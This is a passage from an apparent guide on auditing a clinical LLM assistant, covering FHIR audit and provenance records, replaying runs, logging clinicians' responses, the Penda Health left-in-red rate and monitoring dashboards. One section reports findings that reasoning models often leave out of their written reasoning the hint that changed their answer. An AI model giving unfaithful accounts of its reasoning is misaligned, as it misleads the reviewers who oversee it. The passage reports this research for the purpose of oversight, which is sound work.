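FHIR, the standard for exchanging health data, applies these ideas to the patient's chart. It stores data as resources, each describing one kind of thing, such as a measurement or an order. Two types of resource hold audit and provenance records. HL7, which publishes FHIR, has mapped both to PROV, so software can convert between them.

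The AuditEvent resource records that someone or something read, created, changed or deleted data. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, a draft for the next release of FHIR, lists each participant as a separate agent and has a field for who initiated the event. For the weight lookup, the record could name the assistant and the clinical officer, with the officer marked as the initiator. An investigator could then see that the assistant had fetched the weight, which the clinic's ordinary access log would not show.

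AuditEvent also has fields for the outcome, the policy that authorised each agent, and the data involved. The data reference should point to a specific version of the item. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* (2025) includes a template for recording the use of an access token.

HL7 expects some events to be logged twice, once by the application and once by the server that supplied the data. A reviewer can compare the two records to check for gaps. If the EHR recorded that the assistant read the chart at 10:04 but the assistant's trace contains no tool call at that time, the trace is incomplete.

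The Provenance resource records how an item in the chart was created or changed. The weight lookup would produce an AuditEvent but no Provenance, because it changed nothing. An order placed by the assistant would need both. If a developer adds the run identifier to both, a reviewer can start from an order in the chart and find the trace of the run that placed it.

FHIR's AuditEvent and Provenance are already in use, but their details may change. HL7's *Dependency Graph for AuditEvent* lists 5.0.0 as the current version of FHIR in early 2026, with Release 6 at its first full ballot. In November, the draft of Release 6 still contained notes to balloters. HL7 Austria's *EU_AIAuditEvent* (2026), a version of AuditEvent for AI, is an early draft at version 0.1.0.

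### HL7's label for data that AI has influenced

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking chart entries that AI helped to write, so that clinicians can identify them. Software must add the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") to every resource that AI has produced or altered, even if AI affected only part of it. Another label can mark that part.

The label does not show which AI system was involved, how much it contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. These details go in a Provenance resource, which can also identify the prompt, the chart data the system received and the person who checked its output. Provenance is optional under the guide, so a hospital that needs the details has to require them itself.

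The label also depends on the software that creates the data. HL7 describes it as a declaration by that software, and the guide does not cover how to detect AI use. If the clinical officer read the assistant's advice and typed the amoxicillin order into the EHR by hand, the EHR might have no way to detect that AI was involved, and the order would carry no label.

At a meeting in August 2026, one of the guide's authors acknowledged that it does not cover chains of AI systems, where one system's output is another's input. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a software company's notes on the meeting, describes how a developer in Germany handles them. His product turns a doctor's dictation into text, removes identifying details, and uses an LLM to extract data for the chart, which the doctor then approves. The product saves the dictated text as a separate resource with its own Provenance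 before the LLM receives it, so a reviewer can tell whether an error came from the speech recognition or the LLM. The product was running in two practices with about ten doctors.

In late November 2026, HL7 was still preparing version 1.0.0 of the guide for trial use and described the current text as "not an authorized publication". According to HL7's list of changes, the label became mandatory only after the ballot version, so a product built to that version might record Provenance but omit the label. A hospital that asks for conformity with the guide should therefore name the version.

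| Standard | What it records | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | The steps of a run and how they connect | In development; no official release from the new repository by 21 August |
| W3C PROV | How data, actions and responsible parties relate | Established standard since 2013 |
| FHIR AuditEvent | Who read or changed which data | Published; next release in draft |
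| FHIR Provenance | How an item in the chart came about | Published; next release in draft |
| AI Transparency on FHIR | Which items AI influenced | Version 1.0.0 in preparation in November |

### Can a run be replayed?

A reviewer may want to rerun the assistant to see whether it repeats the mistake. Suppose someone at the clinic enters the clinical officer's question again in July 2026. The assistant looks up the most recent weight and now receives 16 kg, which someone entered at the return visit on 1 June. It recommends three tablets. The assistant then appears to work correctly, but the rerun doesn't show what happened on 12 May.

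The clinic can get closer to the original run by using the saved results of the tool calls:

| Step | New run in July | Run with saved data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lookup | Returns 16 kg | Uses the saved 13 kg |
| Guideline search | May find a newer edition | Uses the saved passage |
| Dose calculation | Calculates with 16 kg | Gives 38 mg/kg again if the calculator is unchanged |
| Model calls | Use version 15 of the hidden instructions | Use version 14, but the answer may still vary |

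Only the model calls may not be reproducible, because the provider may have withdrawn the model and the choice of words is partly random. Some providers let the software set a seed, a number that controls this choice, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result.

Small differences add up over a long run. The average agreement of 95.4% in the San Diego pilot conceals differences between questions. The figure was 98.9% for whether a patient had refused treatment, which is usually a documented fact, but 86.4% for whether there was an infection, which required the model to interpret clinical notes. If each model call repeats with probability p, and the calls vary independently, a run with n calls repeats in full with probability

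P = pⁿ

At p = 0.954, a run with four model calls would repeat 83% of the time, and a run with 20 calls 39% of the time. These are rough illustrations, because the San Diego model gave short answers to fixed questions and did not choose tools. A reviewer should compare the doses rather than the exact wording, since two differently worded answers can recommend the same treatment.

A log therefore usually lets reviewers reconstruct what happened without running the assistant again, but not repeat the run exactly. In the pneumonia case, the trace is enough to establish that the tool returned 13 kg, that the model received this value and that the calculator used it. Reviewers can also estimate how often the model gives the same advice in that situation by running it repeatedly with the saved data.

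Reconstructing a run also requires knowing how the system was configured at the time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a hypothetical assistant that drafts visit notes. A hospital notices delays in following up abnormal test results and wants to know whether the assistant contributed. To find out, it needs to know which version was active, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved its wider use. Ojewale and colleagues write that such details are often scattered across supplier documents, EHR settings and emails. Linking every trace to the clinic's change record would avoid having to search through these sources.

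### Why the model's written reasoning is weak evidence

In its written reasoning, a model can leave out information that influenced its answer, or give a reason that played no part in it.

A model's written reasoning can read well and still omit what changed its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were not clinical decisions, so the percentages may not apply to a current assistant.

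In the pneumonia case, the model might have written that it chose two tablets because the child's symptoms were mild. The trace would still show that it had received a weight of 13 kg and a guideline that gives two tablets for that weight. When the model's stated reasoning conflicts with the tool calls, the reviewer should rely on the tool calls to establish what data the model received. The reviewer should treat the reasoning as a possible explanation and test it by changing the weight and rerunning the prompt.

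The full reasoning may not be available. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the project's AI fields, includes a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning. A log with only that number would show that the model had produced reasoning, but not the reasoning's content.

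## How is the clinician's response to a recommendation recorded?

The trace of a run ends with the assistant's answer. In the pneumonia case, it shows why the assistant recommended two tablets, but the child received two tablets because the clinical officer ordered them. To reconstruct that part of the consultation, a reviewer also needs to know what the screen displayed and what the clinical officer did next.

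### The possible responses

Each kind of response leaves a different event in the log, provided that the software records it:

| Response | Event in the log | What the event cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Not displayed | An output with no display event after it | Whether the clinician would have followed the advice |
| Displayed but not opened | A notice on the screen, with no "opened" event after it | Whether the clinician noticed it |
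| Acknowledged | The clinician closed a pop-up or pressed "OK" | Whether the clinician read it |
| Accepted | The clinician pressed "Accept" or signed the suggested order unchanged | Whether the clinician would have done the same without the advice |
| Edited | The draft and the version the clinician signed | Why the clinician changed it |
| Overridden without a reason | The clinician dismissed the advice or ordered something else | Why the clinician disagreed |
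| Overridden with a reason | The same, plus a code or comment | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Display must be logged as a separate event because the assistant can generate an answer that no one sees. The network may be slow, the clinician may have closed the chart, or the assistant may be running in shadow mode, which logs outputs without showing them. In the pneumonia case, the answer appeared at 10:05:20 and the clinical officer pressed "Accept" 71 seconds later. If it had appeared at 10:08, after the order, the officer could not have acted on it.

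The log should keep every event and leave the response to be classified in later analysis, since a clinician may dismiss a warning at 10:06 and follow it at 10:15. It also needs a cut-off after which a clinician who hasn't reacted is counted as not responding. A clinic could close the record of each recommendation at the end of the visit and mark any that drew no reaction as "no response".

A clinician may accept a recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. A recorded acceptance therefore does not show that the clinician judged the advice to be right.

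### The feedback message in CDS Hooks

CDS Hooks is an HL7 standard through which an EHR calls outside decision-support software at set points in a clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order. The software returns its advice as cards, and a card can contain suggestions for the clinician to accept. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, version 2.0.1, also defines a feedback message that the EHR can send back to the software. If the pneumonia recommendation had been a card, the message might look like this (with shortened identifiers, and assuming the clinic is three hours ahead of UTC, the time standard that the message uses):

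```
{
  "feedback": [
    {
      "card": "7f3a",
      "outcome": "accepted",
      "acceptedSuggestions": [ { "id": "e56e" } ],
      "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-05-12T07:06:31Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The clinician's response can only be recorded as "accepted" or "overridden". An override may include a coded reason, a comment, both or neither, so closing a recommendation card without explanation counts as an override.

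If the clinician ignores the card, the EHR sends nothing, partly because the clinician may still act on it later. The EHR also does not report an acceptance if the card or suggestion has no identifier. Feedback is optional for the decision-support software and only recommended for the EHR. If the software's provider receives no feedback, it therefore cannot tell whether the clinician ignored the card, the EHR never displayed it, or the hospital's system does not send feedback.

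These gaps can distort an acceptance rate. Suppose an EHR displays 100 cards, and clinicians accept 30, override 10 and ignore 60. The provider receives messages only for the 40 cards that were accepted or overridden, so it calculates an acceptance rate of 75%, although clinicians accepted only 30% of the cards displayed. To calculate the 30% figure, the hospital has to log the displays itself.

The standard has no outcome for an edited suggestion either. Strickland (2021) pointed out in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request* that the message contains only the identifier of the accepted suggestion. If the suggestion is a broad category of diagnosis and the clinician then picks a specific diagnosis within it, the software never receives the specific diagnosis. Similarly, if the clinical officer had accepted the amoxicillin suggestion and changed two tablets to three before signing, the message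 could still read "accepted".

The message also has no field for the person who responded. A reviewer has to find the user in the EHR's original request, and that may be the wrong person if a colleague took over the chart before the response.

HL7 has been cautious about this part of the standard. According to its *Change Log*, HL7 removed an earlier analytics function from version 1.0 to wait until developers had more experience with it, and added feedback in version 2.0. The draft of version 3.0.0 dated 2 December 2026, in HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, keeps the same two outcomes and rejects any other value. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) lists a request, dated 24 November, to publish that release.

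A hospital that wants all seven responses in its log must therefore add its own events, even if its EHR fully supports CDS Hooks. This is especially necessary for an assistant that answers in a chat window, because its answers are not CDS Hooks cards.

### Measuring edits to a draft

When the assistant drafts text, such as a note or a reply to a patient, the clinician's edits are part of the response to the draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* measured these edits at a large academic hospital, where 100 physicians could start each reply from an LLM's draft or a blank page. Over 16 weeks and 919 messages, they used the draft in 58% of replies but kept a large part of its text in only 43% of those, or about 25% of all replies. A log that recorded only the click on the draft would have counted the full 58% as assisted.

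The study compared each draft with the sent message by means of two scores, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, both based on the single words that two texts share. In one version of ROUGE-1, the score is

(words of the draft that reappear in the final text) / (words in the draft)

Replies that kept much of the draft had a ROUGE-1 similarity to it of 86%. Replies written from scratch still scored 16%, because any two messages about the same question share some words. A hospital needs that baseline to interpret its own scores.

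Word overlap is a poor guide to clinical importance. Take the draft "Amoxicillin 250 mg, 2 tablets twice a day for 5 days", which has 11 words if each number counts as one:

| Final text | Shared words | Similarity | Change in dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin 250 mg, 3 tablets twice a day for 5 days | 10 of 11 | 91% | 50% more |
| Give two 250 mg amoxicillin tablets every morning and evening for five days | 6 of 11 | 55% | None |

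A dashboard that flagged heavily edited drafts would pick out the second text and miss the first. The log should keep both versions of the text and compare the drug, dose, frequency and duration separately.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has gone further than most in measuring whether clinicians act on an LLM's advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's tool, AI Consult, worked in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

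In an earlier version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to request feedback. They did so in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. For a safety audit of 100 cases, Penda compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes. Judging whether a recommendation changed anything requires at least these three items.

The 2025 version ran automatically in the background. Whenever a clinician finished typing in one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moved on, the EHR sent the notes so far to the model. Penda had first tried calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

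The model returned a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

| Colour | Meaning | What appeared | What the clinician had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but could open the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical issue | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician could change the plan or leave it unchanged. During testing, acknowledging an alert counted as leaving a field, which triggered another model call, sometimes before the clinician had finished typing. This caused a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups, so the developers changed the trigger to exclude acknowledgements. In a log that did not record what triggered each call, these pop-ups would have looked like independent alerts.

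The green check mark was also a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. In the log, it distinguishes "the tool found no problem" from "the tool did not run".

### The left-in-red rate

Penda's data system let its clinical leaders see the inputs, the colours and the final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They condensed these into one number, the left-in-red rate:

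left-in-red rate = (visits whose final model call in any category was red) / (all visits)

If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, the tool shows a red alert. Removing the drug triggers a new call, which will probably return green or yellow, and the visit is then no longer "left in red". If she keeps the drug, the last call in that category stays red.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it in shadow mode for the others. The rate of visits ending in red in the shadow-mode group indicates what the rate would be if no clinician saw an alert.

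At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda observed clinicians at work and found that the tool had become slow because so many calls were running at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda added weekly coaching from respected colleagues and began telling each clinician with the tool their rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group in shadow mode.

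The rate varied between clinicians. At the 10th percentile, among the clinicians with the fewest unresolved alerts, it fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

The faster software overlapped with the coaching and ranking, so the design cannot separate its effect from theirs. Ranking staff on the number also turns the log into a tool for watching them and gives them a reason to clear flags whether or not the patient benefits.

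### Weaknesses of the left-in-red rate

Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate has at least three possible explanations: clinicians did not see the alerts, saw them but did not read them, or read them and decided against the advice. Unseen alerts need an engineering fix and unread ones need better design or coaching, while rejected ones may mean that the advice was wrong.

One infant in the study died after coming to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda did not yet track acknowledgements, so the investigators could not determine whether the clinician had seen them. A logged display event and acknowledgement event would have shown at least whether the alerts appeared on the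 screen and whether the clinician closed them.

Another problem is that the same model sets and clears the flag. It judges the notes, so a clinician can turn a red flag green by writing more without treating the patient differently. Notes did get longer with the tool, reaching about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 without it. Some of the extra text may reflect more careful examinations, but the flag cannot be used to tell how much.

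The chart can also change too late. Some Penda clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. If one of them then removed an unsuitable drug from the chart, the flag would clear even though the patient already had the drug. To detect this, a reviewer would have to compare the time of the change with the pharmacy's record.

An LLM's assessment may also change from one call to the next. One clinician complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". A flag could clear or appear when the care had not changed.

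Shadow-mode data confirm that some flags clear without anyone seeing them. Among clinicians without the tool, 45–50% of visits had a red output in at least one category on the first call, but 40% had one on the final call, most likely because the clinicians were completing their notes. With the tool, first-call reds fell from 45% to 35% of visits over the study, and 20% were left in red.

Of the gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, some 10 to 15 points were already there on the first call, before the clinician could respond to an alert in that category. Only about 5 to 10 points came from additional clearing of reds after that call. This split is rough because a category can also start green and end red. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop in first-call reds as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. If they are right, the left-in-red rate measures learning as well as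 responses to alerts.

The left-in-red rate also counts justified disagreement as a failure. A clinician reported that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Keeping the injection was probably good care, but it raised the clinician's rate and lowered their rank.

The share of visits left in red also depends on how many categories the tool checks. If 10% of final calls were red in each of four categories, and the categories varied independently, 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of visits would be left in red in at least one category. Adding a category would raise the rate even if care stayed the same, so clinics should also report each category separately. The categories also differ in how well a final red call indicates errors. Independent physicians found more errors in visits left in red for history, diagnosis and treatment,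 but not for investigations.

Despite these weaknesses, the rate helped Penda notice within a month that clinicians were hardly acting on the alerts, and the comparison with shadow mode made that finding hard to dismiss. The rate is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of how well a clinician performs.

### Ratings and annotations

Asking clinicians for feedback avoids some of this guesswork, but few respond. At Saint-Luc in Brussels, users can give each answer a thumbs up or down, choose a reason and add a comment. In the pilot with 28 physicians, Griot and colleagues counted 47 ratings for 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users gave 190 ratings in five months, covering less than 1% of answers.

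Griot and colleagues attribute the low feedback numbers to time pressure, the extra clicks and the fact that users could carry on without rating anything. Users had little reason to rate an answer that was good enough. The pilot's volunteers were also more enthusiastic than ordinary users and knew they were part of a study, so a hospital that estimates its future feedback from a pilot will probably overestimate it.

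Penda's clinicians rated 12.5% of AI Consult's outputs, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. But they ended a fifth of their visits with the tool's alert still red, so positive ratings did not mean that they followed the advice.

A rating can also contradict the comment attached to it. One physician in Brussels gave an answer a thumbs up but commented that it had transcribed a surgical procedure inaccurately. Another marked a statement about palliative care as a hallucination (a claim with no basis in the chart) but added that the team had in fact been considering palliative care and nobody had written it down. A dashboard that counted only the thumbs and the reason codes would misclassify both answers.

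A pilot in Vietnam achieved a higher response rate by giving the task to a dedicated person. Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a non-LLM model that predicts tetanus severity from a wearable sensor. The pilot produced 3,406 records over 289 days for 15 patients at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. Clinicians annotated 1,105 of the records (32%) with their view of the patient's state and the model's performance.

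The log marked an alert as "handled" if it prompted an interaction and "ignored" if it did not. Unlike CDS Hooks, this method records when an alert gets no response, but "ignored" is misleading if nobody was there to respond. The team therefore limited its analysis of responses to 06:00 to 16:00, when study clinicians were available. Any clinic that counts ignored alerts likewise needs its staff rota to check whether someone was available to respond.

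The alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patient, so the results are weak evidence of how a busy ward doctor would respond. Even this clinician was more likely to ignore alerts about the most severely ill patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that the clinician may have been tired of the alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware that the patient was very ill.

Hospitals can also infer responses from what clinicians do next. Griot and colleagues propose logging signals such as the time until the user's next question. In the intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues found that clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours in 74% of cases after an alarm about circulatory failure, against 60% in comparison periods. Lactate builds up in the blood when circulation fails. As with actions that follow an EHR alert, the timing alone does not prove that the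 alarms prompted the extra tests.

### What override reasons add

Unless the log includes the clinician's reason for an override, an override caused by bad advice looks the same as one with another cause. For example, the patient may have refused the treatment, the pharmacy may have run out of the drug, or the clinician may know something that isn't in the chart.

In CDS Hooks, the decision-support software can send a list of possible reasons for not following the advice with the card. The two examples in the standard are "Patient refused" and "Contraindicated", meaning that the treatment would be unsafe for this patient. A list written by the provider might leave out the possibility that the software was wrong, so the deployer should check the list. The ballot version of CDS Hooks 3.0.0 includes an HL7 code list for these reasons, which could make them easier to compare between products.

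Users often leave optional reasons blank. In the Brussels pilot, 21 of the 47 ratings had no reason. Users gave reasons more often for negative ratings, and the most common reason was that the answer had left something out. One such report led to the discovery that the hospital had not indexed its pathology results correctly, so the assistant could not find them. Four of the 16 negative reasons were "other", and only the comments showed that one of those answers was in Spanish and that another had not arrived after three minutes.

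Making the reason compulsory would fill the blanks, but probably with poor data. Clinicians can get past the field fastest by choosing the first item or "other", and that choice looks the same in the log as a considered one. Neither Penda nor Saint-Luc required reasons, so their results do not test this directly. The nearest comparison is Penda's requirement that clinicians close every red pop-up they saw. In the first month, they still left almost as many visits in red as colleagues who saw no alerts, partly because of technical faults.

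A clinician's recorded reason for overriding an alert can be honest but mistaken. In the six hours before one tetanus patient in Vietnam reached the most severe grade of the disease, the clinician dismissed five alerts or marked them as uncertain. The annotations recorded what the clinician believed at the time, but the patient's later course suggested that the alerts had been right. A provider that used such overrides to retrain its model or to switch off unpopular alerts could remove useful ones.

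A clinic will get better data by asking for a reason only when a clinician overrides high-risk advice, such as a dose or an urgent referral. The list of reasons should be short and include "advice is wrong", "chart is out of date", "not available here" and "patient declined", with space for a comment. Clinicians should also be able to skip the question, because a blank is easier to interpret than a false answer.

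In the pneumonia case, the clinical officer might have weighed the child, ordered three tablets and chosen "chart is out of date". The clinic would then have known to look for other children whose doses the assistant had calculated from old weights.

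## What can a dashboard show about output patterns and data quality?

When a clinician overrides a dose because the patient's charted weight is out of date, the clinic learns about one such case. A dashboard can show how often the assistant relies on old weights by automatically counting them across all the clinic's event records and plotting the counts by day or week.

A dashboard can track many useful figures without anyone judging whether the assistant's advice was right. For example, a clinic can calculate the share of children's doses that were based on a weight recorded more than three months earlier. Such figures cover every consultation and can be ready within a day, whereas checking the advice itself takes expert reviewers or another model. They can show that something has changed, and often where, but not whether patients are getting good advice.

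Much of the evidence comes from the four MedLog pilots that Noori and colleagues describe. The pilots show what event records can reveal, but only the San Diego system was an LLM and none was a bedside assistant. Reports from 2026 on the assistants at Stanford and Duke provide some of the missing evidence, mainly on usage, speed and errors.

### Missing, old and changed inputs

Each signal on a dashboard needs an owner, a named person who investigates when it changes. For the inputs, a clinic could start with these:

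| Signal | Example | Likely cause | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fields | Dosing requests with no weight | Broken scales, or a new form without a weight field | Clinic manager |
| Old values | Children's doses based on a weight more than three months old | Staff do not weigh every child | Nurse in charge |
| Failed lookups | Allergy requests that return an error | Network fault, expired access token or EHR upgrade | IT staff |
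| Changed units or codes | A shift in the usual range of a test result | New laboratory equipment or a new code list | Laboratory or EHR manager |

The dashboard should count each data problem only among the requests it affects. For example, a missing weight matters when the assistant calculates a child's dose but not when it summarises a referral letter, so the clinic should report missing weights as a share of dosing requests.

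Failed lookups are easy to undercount if the software retries them. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into chart entries. Several of them work for its developer, Canvas Medical. At least one error occurred in 6.6% of attempts to generate a note, but retries resolved 94.2% of the errors, so 99.6% of attempts succeeded. A dashboard that displayed only the 99.6% success rate would hide nearly all the errors. A clinic should plot retries too, because they may increase before users notice a problem.

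Changes of unit are harder to spot because each value can look normal. If a clinic's new scales show pounds and a nurse types the number into a field for kilograms, an 8 kg baby is recorded as weighing 17.6 kg. A check of weight against age would catch the error, but a check of weight alone would not, because 17.6 kg is a plausible weight for a five-year-old.

Clalit Health Services in Israel caught a change of this kind, according to Noori and colleagues. Clalit used a conventional model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, its monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Clalit traced the shift to a new testing kit that its laboratories had adopted in March. Even without correction, the effect on patients would have been small. In a simulation, about 1% of patients had a predicted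 risk that was off by more than one percentage point after 18 months. The same shift in a test with more influence on the model's predictions could have done more harm.

A change in the inputs is weaker evidence of trouble for an LLM than for a model like Clalit's. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals expect a conventional model to get worse as its patients come to differ from those in its training data. An LLM was never trained for one task in one population, so a change in the patients does not necessarily mean worse answers. Kellogg and colleagues expect more trouble from prompts, outdated knowledge and the setting where people use the model. Their argument does not extend to errors in the data, such as a weight in the wrong units, which can lead to a wrong dose with any model.

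Stanford directly tests whether its assistant, ChatEHR, still receives the right data. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team saves the records of sets of test patients, then periodically extracts some of those records again and compares them with the saved copies. A difference means that retrieval has failed or that the way staff document care has changed. A small clinic could run the same comparison every night with ten invented patients.

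A change of settings can also reduce the data available to the assistant. At Duke, Scout's users choose how far back to search in the chart. Yeh and colleagues report that 31.7% of tasks in May 2026 searched the whole record, but by July Duke had phased out that option in favor of a two-year window. When the assistant finds no history of a disease, that result means less if the search covered only two years, so a dashboard should include the search window among the inputs.

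Faults in the log can look like changes in care. Yeh and colleagues excluded 1,706 of 82,171 records from Scout, mostly because they were duplicates or appeared to have data in the wrong columns. If such duplicates all came from one week, a dashboard would show a surge in use that never happened. Selective logging can also distort error rates. If a hospital keeps detailed traces only for runs that meet a risk rule, any error rate it calculates from those traces applies to risky runs, not to the assistant as a whole.

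### How old data can look reassuring

The clearest example of a data problem in the MedLog pilots comes from the intensive care unit in Bern. A conventional model called BEACON estimates every five minutes whether a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. One of its inputs is the patient's lactate level, which staff measure only when they order a test.

Noori and colleagues studied patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours and grouped BEACON's predictions by the age of the last lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, even though these patients were also about to deteriorate.

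Noori and colleagues suggest that BEACON partly uses recent testing as a sign that doctors are worried. If nobody has ordered a test for a day, the model treats the patient as stable. A clinician may mistake a falling score for improvement when it reflects only the lack of a recent result.

BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one. But their analysis excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when old data cause the problem.

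A dashboard could have plotted predicted risk against the age of the data without using patient outcomes. The plot would have shown lower scores for patients with older results, but not whether those scores were wrong, because patients who need fewer tests are often healthier. Noori and colleagues needed the outcomes to determine that. For an LLM assistant, the equivalent check is to compare the share of red alerts in visits with and without recent measurements. A large difference is a reason to review some of the cases.

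The Bern team also used event records to check a complaint from ward clinicians that alarms were frequent just after patients arrived. They confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. Alarms in that hour were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so they did little to distinguish the two groups. The team therefore withheld alerts during that hour, when doctors are usually at the bedside.

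### Changes in the answers

The outputs offer more signals, again with suggested causes and owners:

| Signal | Likely cause of a change | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | Outage, new staff or a faulty trigger | IT staff |
| Share of red, yellow and green alerts | Season, new instructions or a new model | Clinical lead |
| Refusals to answer | New safety settings at the provider | Provider's support contact |
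| Length of answers | New model or new hidden instructions | Person who maintains the instructions |
| Claims without a source | Failed document search | Developer |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Unclear notes or a new model | Developer and clinical lead |
| Response time | Long charts or an overloaded server | IT staff |

A change in task volume is hard to interpret without the number of users. Yeh and colleagues found that the number of Scout tasks rose by 54.9% between the weeks of 15 and 22 June 2026, while the number of active users rose by only 8.8%. Existing users were doing more with it. The most active fifth of users accounted for 59% of all tasks, so a new habit among a few heavy users can change a hospital's totals.

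The mix of questions affects nearly every other output signal. For example, answers get longer when more clinicians ask for summaries, even if the model hasn't changed. Stanford's dashboard therefore sorts queries by task. When clinicians checked 100 queries, they agreed with the software's choice of medical task 73.5% of the time on average, so a small change in the task mix could be due to sorting errors.

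Refusals are hard to count because a model may decline without using a standard phrase, and a phrase like "Please consult a specialist" can be either a refusal or the correct advice. A clinic can search for common refusal phrases to get a rough weekly count, and read a few examples whenever the count rises sharply.

Claims without a source are easier to count if the assistant is supposed to cite everything. In May 2026, Duke found that part of Scout's search could fail after it had begun to return evidence, leaving the model to answer without any. The software had checked for evidence too early to detect the failure. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release. They found this fault during testing, but a count of uncited answers would be a useful safeguard against similar faults. The count does not show whether a citation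 supports the claim next to it.

The slowest response times matter more than the typical one. Scout's median was 39.9 seconds, but one task in ten took more than 153 seconds, long enough for a clinician to give up. These figures exclude tasks with no logged response. Yeh and colleagues had response times for 66,286 of the 73,969 tasks in the weeks they analysed, so a dashboard should show the share of tasks without a response time next to the median.

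Timing each step separately can show where delays occur. ChatEHR returned most answers in under 20 seconds but took up to 50 seconds for large records. Assembling the patient's record took about two-thirds of that time, and over 95% for complex records, so a faster model would hardly have shortened the wait for those records.

### When repeated answers disagree

If a model gives different answers to the same question about the same data, at least one of them is wrong or the question is unclear. A clinic can measure this inconsistency without knowing which answer is right.

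The San Diego pilot measured agreement among repeated answers for 48 patients, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model gave seven answers each time, which form 21 pairs, and Noori and colleagues scored agreement as the share of pairs that matched. If six answers match and one differs, only 15 of the 21 pairs match, and the score falls to 71%.

Average agreement was 95.4%, but the answers were all the same for only 83.6% of patient-question pairs. Two questions about discharge show how the need to interpret notes lowers agreement. Agreement was 98.9% on where the patient went on leaving hospital, which staff usually record explicitly. It was only 90.0% on whether a note showed that the patient had already left, because the model had to distinguish a discharge from a transfer between wards or a trip to another department for a procedure. On this second question, the model contradicted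 itself at least once for 36.6% of the patients.

Noori and colleagues saw no sign of a shift over three months, but the study was short. A clinic with an LLM assistant could repeat a small sample of its questions every night and plot how well the answers agree. This would take far fewer queries than asking every question seven times. A drop in agreement after a model update would be a reason to test the new version.

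### Control charts and the cumulative sum

All these figures vary from week to week, so someone has to decide which changes deserve attention. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a review of how hospitals can monitor AI, recommends control charts, a method from industrial quality control. The review distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which has a specific cause that someone can find. A control chart plots a figure over time with limits that ordinary fluctuation rarely crosses, often set three standard deviations (σ) above and below the average.

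In an invented clinic network, the assistant normally raises a red alert in 20% of visits. Unlike the left-in-red rate, this red rate counts an alert whatever the clinician did next. The weekly rate normally has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the chart's upper limit is 20 + 3 × 2 = 26%. Over four weeks, the rate is 21, 23, 24 and 25%. The chart raises no alarm because the rate stays below the limit, even though it rises every week.

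A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such a slow rise by adding up the small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

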